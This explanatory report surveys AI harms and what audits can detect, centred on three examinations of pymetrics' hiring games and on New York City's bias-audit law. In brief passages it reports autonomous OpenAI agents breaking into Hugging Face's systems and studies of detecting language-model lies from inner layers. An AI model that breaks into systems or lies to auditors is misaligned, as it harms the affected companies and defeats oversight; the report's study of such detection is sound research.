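# Harms from AI Systems and Which of Them Audits Can Detect

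## Kinds of harm from AI, and what an audit examines

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank job applicants, assess benefit claims, match faces, recommend videos and hold conversations, and some of these systems harm people. An AI system harms a person, a group or society when it causes or contributes to a setback to their interests. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of how organisations respond after harm occurs, uses nearly the same definition. The definition includes "contributes to" because a person usually plays a part in the harm too, such as an official who accepts a risk score or a stalker who misuses an app that works as its makers intended.

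An audit examines an AI system, its records or the organisation running it against a stated standard and reports the findings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists seven laws and directives in Europe and North America that call for audits or similar assessments, although one of them, a US federal bill, had not passed when the paper was written. How much such rules protect people depends on which harms auditors can find, and some kinds of harm are much harder to find than others.

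### The main kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 papers and frameworks and sorts the harms it finds into five categories.

Allocative harm is the loss of an opportunity or a resource, as when a lender's software denies a Black applicant a mortgage that it would have granted to a similar white applicant. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some groups than for others. In one test of speech recognition that Shelby and colleagues cite, the word error rate was about 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People whom such products serve poorly describe changing how they talk to get a usable result. Representational harm is demeaning or stereotyped portrayal. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 2013 that online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often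 beside searches for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones.

Interpersonal harm is a broader category that covers health, safety, privacy and control over one's own life. One woman kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app to stop. A father learned that his daughter was pregnant because shopping analytics had inferred it. Another woman, who had recently left a controlling boyfriend, found her car's air conditioning switching off as she drove. Customer support helped her discover that a second person was using the car's app.

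Societal harm affects institutions and whole populations. For example, automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look like a majority view. Shelby and colleagues also include environmental damage and job loss in this category. They observe that people often feel such harms indirectly, and that the harms need not result from a single incident or faulty output. This makes them hard to detect by testing one system.

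The team finished sorting its sources in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made chatbots a mass product, so its categories rest on little evidence about how long conversations with a machine affect people. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) covers some of what is missing. It merged 74 earlier taxonomies into a database of 1,725 risks, which the public version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, arranges in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation and economic damage appear in both catalogues under similar names. The newer one adds domains for malicious actors, who use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or humiliating sexual imagery; for people who come to depend on an AI system emotionally or materially; and for systems that fail under unfamiliar conditions or pursue goals of their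 own. The database also records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system goes into use.

A risk listed in a catalogue may never materialise. For events that the press has reported, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points to the AIAAIC repository, an open collection of more than 2,200 AI incidents. The associated harm taxonomy has nine categories and 69 subcategories, but more categories do not by themselves make harms easier to find. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written at the audit firm Eticas, argues that almost all existing taxonomies name risks without showing how to test a real system for them. This criticism is fair, although Eticas has a commercial interest in making it because it sells such testing.

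### What auditors have looked for

Published audits cover a much narrower range of harms than the catalogues do. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 papers, kept 62 audits of algorithms in commercial or public use, and sorted them by the main problem each team investigated.

- Distortion accounted for 29 audits. The system gives a misleading picture of some underlying reality, as when search results lean towards one political party.
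- Discrimination accounted for 21. The system treats or affects people differently by race, sex, age, location or class.
- Misjudgement accounted for seven. The system simply gets things wrong: in one audit of advertisers' data, some people whom the data labelled as corporate executives were unemployed.
- Exploitation accounted for five. In Bandy's usage this means improper use of personal information or of other people's content, and has nothing to do with the exploitation of workers.

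Nearly half of the audits, 30 of the 62, concerned Google.

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the count to the end of 2024 and found 176 audits. The skew had grown, with distortion making up more than two thirds of the studies in every year since 2018. Search was the subject of 78 audits, recommendation of 55 and generative AI of 13, although the reviewers suspect that researchers often test generative systems without calling the work an audit. Some 132 of the studies examined content in English, and none examined content in Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers.

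These audits cover some categories of harm much better than others. Audits of discrimination address lost opportunities, worse service and demeaning portrayal, while audits of distortion and exploitation address information and privacy. Hardly any address distress, violence between people who know each other, or the loss of work. The gaps are partly due to how the reviews defined their scope. Urman and colleagues counted only systems that the public can use directly, which excludes police face-matching software. But Bandy included such systems and still found only four audits in criminal justice. The most likely reason is that researchers audit systems they can query from a desk, such as search engines, so the counts are weak evidence of which systems do the most damage.

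Audits also reach some regions less than others. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across the Global South. In Latin America, its researchers know of only one fully published audit by an outside firm working with the organisation concerned. That audit examined Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals are about to deteriorate.

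### Kinds of audit, and who performs them

Audit studies are older than AI. Government economists developed them to detect racial discrimination in housing. Two testers with matching incomes and stories, one Black and one white, ask about the same flat, and the researchers compare the answers. To study hiring, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan later sent employers invented résumés instead of testers, under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal. Online audits replace testers with "sock puppets", programs that impersonate users. In a 2020 study that Bandy describes, puppets posing as white web users received more housing advertisements, while puppets posing as African Americans received more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes.

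All of these are black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the inputs and outputs. Cen and Alur argue that this method works better on software than on people. Testing a firm's human recruiters means gathering them all and giving them many applications to review, and recruiters who know about the test can hide their preferences. An auditor can easily run thousands of cases through a program.

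In a code audit, the auditor also has the source code, the documentation or the training data. Such audits are rare. Bandy found four, while Urman and colleagues found one, of open-source news apps, and attributed the scarcity to the secrecy of most commercial algorithms. Code audits can reveal problems that outsiders would struggle to notice. Researchers who studied the code of a forensic DNA program in New York City found that a supposedly minor change made the program discard data. As a result, it more often excluded people whose DNA was in a sample and included people whose DNA was not.

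A process audit examines how an organisation builds, checks and runs its system. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) similarly distinguishes audits of governance from audits of models or applications. According to *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audit practice, most work consists of case studies of single products, and investigations with a wider scope rely more on interviews, surveys and workshops. A process auditor can establish that nobody tested a tool before its launch, which is a serious finding but doesn't show whether the tool hurt anyone.

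Cen and Alur also distinguish auditors by their relationship to the organisation being audited. An internal auditor works for the organisation. An external auditor is an outsider it hires, usually under a contract that fixes the scope. A third-party auditor has no such contract, and may be a regulator, a journalist, a charity or an academic. More independent auditors tend to have less access. Most AI audits are internal, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out, and the public does not always hear of them. Outsiders who are given access may face tight restrictions. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed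 in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from their report.

### What each level of access can show

Cen and Alur discuss the different parts of a system that a company can open to an auditor. In the training data, the examples from which a model learned, an auditor may find that some group barely appears, which often leads to poor performance for that group. But developers can build very different models from the same data, so an auditor cannot tell from the data alone how the finished product behaves.

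The training procedure includes the objective, the quantity that developers set the software to maximise. Around 2017, one of Facebook's objectives for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the objective in 2017 could have asked the company to justify it, but could not have predicted its effects from the weight alone.

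X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system without the values the system had learned in training. Outsiders could see that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user did not follow, but they could not work out how the system would rank a given post.

Auditors need access to the trained model to see how the system in use behaves, and the level of access varies. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's weights, its learned values, to inspecting every component as well. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. It ties the evidence to the actual product, exposes few trade secrets, and lets auditors reuse the same test after developers rebuild the model. Cen and Alur concede that auditors cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed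 good practice, and that a test of average behaviour may not show whether the system treated a particular person unreasonably.

They also wrote that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This claim is too strong because it assumes the company passes on the system's real answers, and Cen's later work with Goyal and Ho shows why that assumption matters. The team trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of answers it had, and how much access it had to the inside of the audited model.

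Access to a model's inner layers hardly helped auditors estimate a standard fairness measure, the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups. Across 1,650 small classifiers, giving a reasonably large auditing network more of the model's answers cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. But when the developer cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input, an auditor who saw only the predictions scored about 0.5 for detection, however many there were, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Seeing the raw scores and inner layers raised the average to roughly 0.7.

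These were toy models with five inputs and synthetic data, so the exact figures will not carry over to commercial systems, but the reasoning should. A gap between two averages is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them will find it, but a well-chosen false answer looks like any other answer.

Goyal and colleagues' third test was to distinguish lies from honest replies by large language models, the software behind chatbots. An auditing network given one of the model's inner layers and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one given 3,000 transcripts and no inner layer. Deeper access does not guarantee detection either, because even with full access and the most data, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie missing from the network's training.

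### What an audit needs in order to find a harm

Bandy lists four ingredients of a successful audit: a system that faces the public, a suspected problem, a convincing baseline and a metric. This is good advice for researchers who have already chosen a target they can access, but whether auditors can detect a given harm at all depends on slightly different conditions.

An audit needs something definite to examine. Sweeney could run 2,184 name searches and record the advertisements, but an auditor cannot query a labour market in which thousands of employers, each with different tools, are hiring fewer people. Even a single workplace may combine several models with human staff. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews 58 documents on auditing such combinations, over a third of which deal with health care, and describes a fragmented field with ambiguous terms.

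The auditor also needs a standard to compare the system with. Researchers who studied Google's image results for occupations concluded that women appeared too rarely by comparing the results with US labour statistics. Sometimes the standard is a formula. Cen and Alur express one common rule as |r₁ − r₂| ≤ η, where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which a tool selects members of two groups and η is the largest difference allowed. (The impact ratio, familiar from US hiring, divides the rates instead of subtracting them.) Somebody must also decide whether to presume that the system complies when there is little evidence. Presuming compliance rewards the company for handing over as little data as possible, while presuming noncompliance gives it a reason to supply whatever evidence would clear it.

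Harmful portrayals are harder to measure. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman and colleagues (2023) identified four types of harm from software that labels images and found no one-to-one match between those types and the available measurements. They also showed that trying to reduce one type may hinder efforts to reduce another.

Whether an audit can detect a harm often depends on access to the right data. An algorithm at DUO, the Dutch agency that handles student grants, used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, but not ethnicity. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that after DUO gave outside auditors data and documentation, they established that the algorithm indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. Critics without such cooperation often lack realistic data on the people affected. *The Fall of an Algorithm*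 (2024), a study of abandoned systems, found that some critics addressed this by asking members of the public to donate their own records.

Last, the harm has to appear in what the auditor examines, and during the examination. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The benchmark measures how often the model reveals email addresses placed in its input. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of disclosure, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. An auditor who tested only the prompt without examples would have reported no disclosures, which is why the firm grades a system on its worst score rather than its average.

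Developers also update their systems often, and Bandy warns that audit findings can go out of date quickly. Some harms never appear in a system's outputs. With the car's air conditioning, every command in the app's log could have been valid and every response correct. An auditor could have seen the harm only by knowing that the commands came from a man the driver had left.

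## The pymetrics hiring test, examined three times

Hiring software is a promising target for an audit because it records a result for every applicant, and US regulators have long had a numerical standard for judging those results. Outsiders rarely see the records, but pymetrics, a company founded in 2013 that screens job applicants with online games, is an exception. It paid academics to inspect its code in 2020, published an analysis of its own results, and gave a different group of academics the records of about 4.2 million applications. The paid auditors and the company both concluded that the tool met the US standard. The second group of academics found that it fell short in about a tenth of the jobs with enough data to test.

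### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that pymetrics adapted from psychological experiments. Nobody wins or loses. The software records how people play, and the version that auditors saw in 2020 turned each person's play into 64 numbers, called features. One game involves popping balloons and measures appetite for risk. Other features are supposed to capture processing speed, trust, altruism and the ability to plan.

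pymetrics then builds a model for the role that a client wants to fill. At least 50 of the client's current employees in that role, preferably strong performers, play the same games, and an algorithm learns to tell their play apart from that of people in the company's database. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, therefore measures how closely an applicant resembles the people who already hold the job. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the study of 4.2 million applications, use the cut-off that pymetrics itself uses when it publishes results: a score above 0.5 means "recommend" and a score below it means "do not recommend".

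In the researchers' data, the models recommended an average of 58.2% of the applicants to each position. A typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They could not see the employers' final decisions, and some recruiters may have considered applicants the models did not recommend.

### The four-fifths rule

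Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of their race or sex. It also covers adverse impact, where a procedure that never mentions race or sex still selects far fewer people from one group. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted guidelines with a rule of thumb for detecting adverse impact.

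The calculation starts with the selection rate, s, which is the number of people in a group whom the tool recommends divided by the number in the group who applied. The impact ratio compares a group's rate, s₁, with the rate of the group selected most often, s₂:

r = s₁ / s₂

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Small numbers can produce a low ratio by luck, so Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to pass a significance test:

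z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the share of applicants the tool recommended in both groups combined. If the tool's underlying selection rate were the same for both groups, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in 20.

Suppose 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants pass the screen for a finance job. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, the overall pass rate p is 0.4, and z is about −2.9, so the screen fails both tests. If 3 of 10 and 5 of 10 passed instead, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would be only about −0.9, and the difference could be due to chance.

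A tool that fails is not automatically unlawful. Regulators may investigate, and the employer can respond that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business.

Federal agencies have begun to abandon the guidelines. The law firm NT Lakis reports that a Justice Department opinion in June 2026 found them inconsistent with Title VII, and that the federal personnel office then stopped referring to them. On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers remain liable for adverse impact under Title VII itself. Auditors can still calculate whether a test meets the four-fifths threshold, but the threshold has lost much of its official backing.

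### The code audit of 2020

In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University, and that summer four researchers there examined its software. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues set out to check one claim, that every model passes the four-fifths rule before pymetrics deploys it.

pymetrics paid for the work. To protect their independence, the auditors took the money as a grant to the university, collected all of it before they delivered any findings, and published the contract and the budget. They did not tell the company which tests they planned. They could publish unfavourable results, provided that they first gave pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the conference paper, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, which states that the company did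 not alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors received a blank copy of the template in which pymetrics data scientists build models, six completed copies from recent client projects, and a seventh completed copy with its data. They spent most of their time on the seventh. pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects between January and October of that year.

The code calculated the impact ratio correctly for the seven groups that the EEOC defines, and no model used race or sex as an input. The team then tested whether a dishonest client who could supply any employee data could trick the system. They fed the software synthetic data in which, for example, white men were heavily over-represented. Every path through the code led to the bias check. The attack failed each time, because the software either found no model that passed and stopped, or found a compliant model despite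 the bad data.

The software did not prevent a careless or malicious pymetrics data scientist from uploading a model without running the bias check. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and on review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought gave reasonable protection.

The team also noticed that Black players tended to have more missing values in their records. pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players, which could misrepresent groups who play differently. The team refilled the gaps in the test data using six other methods and reran the bias check. The model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. A researcher who saw only the model's recommendations could hardly have found this weakness or shown that it made little difference.

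"We are comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit," the team wrote, subject to important stated qualifications. By prior agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not ask whether the games measure anything useful at work, and they left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

pymetrics described the exercise more broadly. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics says that the company hired the Northeastern team to ensure that its tests did not have a disparate impact by race or gender. A reader could easily take this as a finding about job applicants. The auditors had examined how pymetrics builds its models, using data on past players.

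### The company's own averages

Researchers at pymetrics compared pass rates among roughly 400,000 real applicants screened by 60 models that the company had built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, both compared with white applicants, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers concluded that models built to limit disparate impact do so in practice.

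The averages are comfortably above 0.8, but some individual models may have fallen below it. The Black–white ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so 0.8 was only 1.3 standard deviations below their average. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8. The comparisons also left out Asian applicants, who turned out to be the second group facing a serious problem.

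### The same test, one job at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained a much larger set of records, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The records include 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto or edit the research. The team had the applicants' features and scores but not the code, so this was essentially a black-box audit. Its scale was larger than any outsider could reach by sending in test applications.

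When the researchers pooled all the data, they got the same result as the company. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.525 / 0.583, or 0.90, and the ratios for the other groups are higher.

People apply to particular jobs rather than to the whole pool, and adverse impact is assessed one job at a time under the federal guidelines, so the team repeated the test within each position, leaving out any with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. For Black applicants, this left 772 positions, less than half of the total. In 136 of them (17.6%), the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some false positives, so the researchers applied a standard correction, which reduced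 the count to 82 positions (10.6%).

These 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black jobseekers, 25.9% of all the applications that Black jobseekers sent, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The researchers found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions, and those 47 received 14.7% of Asian applications. If the models had recommended each group in the affected positions at the rate of the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

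Adding a warehouse job to the earlier finance job shows how pooling can hide a gap.

| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled figures show no gap between Black and white applicants, but each job fails when tested separately. The warehouse job shows adverse impact against white applicants and the finance job against Black applicants, each with a gap of about 2.9 standard errors. The warehouse job's high pass rate for Black applicants does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

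The economist Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, gives a similar illustration in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) and says it is roughly the pattern the team found. The real data are more lopsided, with only four positions showing adverse impact against white applicants and 82 against Black applicants. Pooling seems to have mainly diluted severe gaps in some jobs with mild ones in many others, and done much less to cancel out opposite biases.

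Coarser groupings hide the problem too. For computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, but 8 of the 48 positions in that group failed. Official guidance for New York City's law on hiring tools nevertheless appears to tell auditors to merge data across positions and employers.

Bommasani and colleagues also examined groups defined by both race and sex, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to test. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, while women as a whole sent 0.6% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against women. Part of the difference arises because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, but an audit that checks race and sex separately would miss the rest.

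Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment (*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, 2026).

### The test group and the real applicants

Pooling made the company's averages look better than the job-by-job results. Models that had each passed a bias check could still fail much the same test in use, most likely because the people in the check differed from the people who applied.

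Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on what it called a bias group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, chosen so that each race and sex had an equal share. The company matched the players to the job by language, device type and occasionally region. Applicants may still differ from this group in education, age or experience, so a model that selects evenly among past players may not select evenly among applicants.

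Wilson and colleagues saw this weakness and said they could not audit it directly. They were partly reassured by the company's promise to recheck each model on actual applicants and withdraw any that failed, but the audit did not cover those rechecks. In a later white paper, pymetrics (2023) again promised "frequent checks" on real applicants. Nobody outside the company has reported how many models it withdrew. Whatever the rechecks caught, nearly 40,000 applications from Black jobseekers still went to positions with adverse impact.

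The search for a compliant model may have added to the problem. pymetrics tried many combinations of features on the bias group and kept one that passed, so it chose that model partly for its results on those particular people. A model chosen this way usually does a little worse with new people, although the effect is probably small with a group of 10,000.

Nobody has established why the models favoured some racial groups. Bana suspects that how people play the games acts as a proxy for race. She says a friend remarked of the balloon game that risk aversion looks different for someone at the poverty line than for someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learn from each employer's existing staff, who may not be diverse. Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence.

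The 2020 audit offers some support for her suspicion. The Northeastern team compared the features of different racial groups and found significant differences in 18% to 33% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test. Men and women differed on an even larger share of features, 30% to 47%, but the later study found adverse impact against women in only 17 positions. Differences in play are therefore not enough to cause adverse impact. It also matters which features a model relies on, and Bommasani and colleagues did not investigate that.

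### Rejection by every employer

The job-by-job results concern groups, but Bommasani and colleagues also looked for a harm to individuals that arises when many employers buy from one vendor. pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them if the person applies to another client. In 42 cases the same model served more than one employer, so applying to another of those employers produced the same score. More often the models differed but used many of the same features.

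The researchers speak of systemic rejection when a person gets no recommendation from any position they apply to. Some people will have such bad luck even if every decision is independent. If the positions have selection rates s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_k, the expected share of people rejected by all k of them is:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If rejections were independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who apply to four positions and 0.02% of those who apply to ten would be rejected from all of them. The researchers calculated this baseline more exactly, using the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to. Actual systemic rejection was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. No recommendation was given to 10% of the people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

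The 4% figure represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom were unsuccessful every time. The 84% of applicants who applied only once could not show the pattern.

Rejections could also cluster because some people are weak candidates whom any set of employers would turn down. To see how rejections cluster without a common vendor, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The rejections in that experiment fitted the independence baseline well. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected under independence. Bommasani and colleagues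 suggest that the extra clustering in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants vary in quality, and separate recruiters would presumably reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge having no independent measure of applicant quality. Their data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing a vendor.

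Because the models always give the same output for the same input, pymetrics could rerun them in a simulation, scoring 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers gave each person a more plausible set of options, made up of models that had screened some of the same applicants as the models that person had faced. These sets averaged 145 models. When the researchers drew positions at random from these sets, a person needed 25 applications to push the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

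An audit of a single employer cannot detect this harm. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If they use the same model, 40% will. Either way, each employer's records show a selection rate of 60%, and the impact ratio could be a perfect 1.0. Inspecting one model does not help either, because the harm depends on how far the models agree and on who applies where. To detect it, an auditor has to track the same people across employers, which the vendor could do because it gave each applicant a single ID.

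Regulators have no comparable data. The EEOC has long required larger companies to report the race and sex of their employees each year, but it collects only anonymous totals, and in December 2026 it voted to drop the requirement (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). Discrimination law also may not cover the people whom every model rejects, because they need not share a race or sex. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from volunteering data, and they recommend that legislators consider forcing vendors to give researchers access.

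### Limits of the evidence

About 60% of the applicants in the study have no recorded race. pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but employers can decline to let the company collect such data, which may explain the gap. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the harm, because some applicants with no recorded race belonged to the affected groups and because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. This is plausible for the totals, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from people who do not.

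The study also applies a US rule to applicants worldwide. The most common city in the data is London, so some of the 82 positions may not be subject to US law.

The records end in December 2022, four months after pymetrics was acquired. They don't cover the product since then, or other vendors' tools that screen résumés or video interviews. Bommasani and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that companies are now building hiring tools on language models and agents.

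None of the independent researchers tested whether the games predict how well people do the job. The Northeastern auditors considered this beyond their expertise as computer scientists. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and they urged the company to publish the results. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on anyone's performance at work. If a tool shows adverse impact, the employer can defend it legally as related to the job, and a challenger can reply that another tool would work equally well with less adverse impact. Without performance data, outsiders cannot check either claim.

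## New York City's bias audit law and the lawsuit against Workday

Academics were able to find adverse impact in the pymetrics records only because the company agreed to share them. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening applicants with certain kinds of software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the employer has published the results. The city was the first government to require this of commercial software. Few employers have published audits, and many of those audits are hard to interpret. A lawsuit by rejected applicants against Workday, a large software vendor, is slowly producing a different kind of evidence.

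### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people. It applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence such as a recruiter's opinion. For example, the law covers a score that counts for 40% of a decision when two other criteria count for 30% each, but not a score weighted equally with the other two. Software that searches a database for people to invite to apply is also exempt, because the law protects only those who have applied for a specific job.

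An employer may use a covered tool only if it has been audited within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the vendor or employer or have a financial interest in either. However, a vendor may arrange the audit itself, and auditors do not need the city's approval.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The city's audits therefore cover Black women as a separate group, which the 2020 audit of pymetrics did not. They do not cover age or disability.

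Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor uses a scoring rate in place of the selection rate:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of all applicants / people in the group

The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. This can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants take a test, and 500 of each score above the median. The audited impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are white and 60 are Black, the ratio of interview rates is 0.06 / 0.14, or 0.43.

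Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. In one example in the city's rules, a tool screens 2,571 people, and the only impact ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women. There are 17 of them, or 0.7% of the total, so the auditor could leave that ratio out. The exemption has a statistical justification, since selecting one more of the 17 would have raised the ratio to 0.90, but it also means the smallest groups can go unexamined year after year.

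Auditors may pool a vendor's records from several employers, even if those employers were filling different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool before, and the rules set no minimum contribution. Pooling can hide failures in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records showed. Where real records are too scarce, the auditor may use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data.

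The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Employers must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of their website. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and what it will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law places all these duties on the employer, not the vendor.

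### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them on company websites (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of position. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an audit. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The team could find follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

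In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. An earlier study, Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), collected 386 ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. That result looks more favourable, but it is compatible with the 53% figure because a complete audit contains 23 ratios. If 4% of all ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 60% of such audits would include at least one.

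Under the city's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

The data used in the audits were a bigger problem. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. One auditor produced the test scores with a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how a tool treats real people.

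Even when an audit used real records, readers often could not tell how many came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures, and the team thought they probably shared underlying analyses. The rules on pooling may allow this, but a JetBlue applicant who reads the company's audit could be looking mostly at results from people who applied elsewhere.

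The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have had. If x applicants have no recorded race and all of them belong to the group in question, then:

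selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

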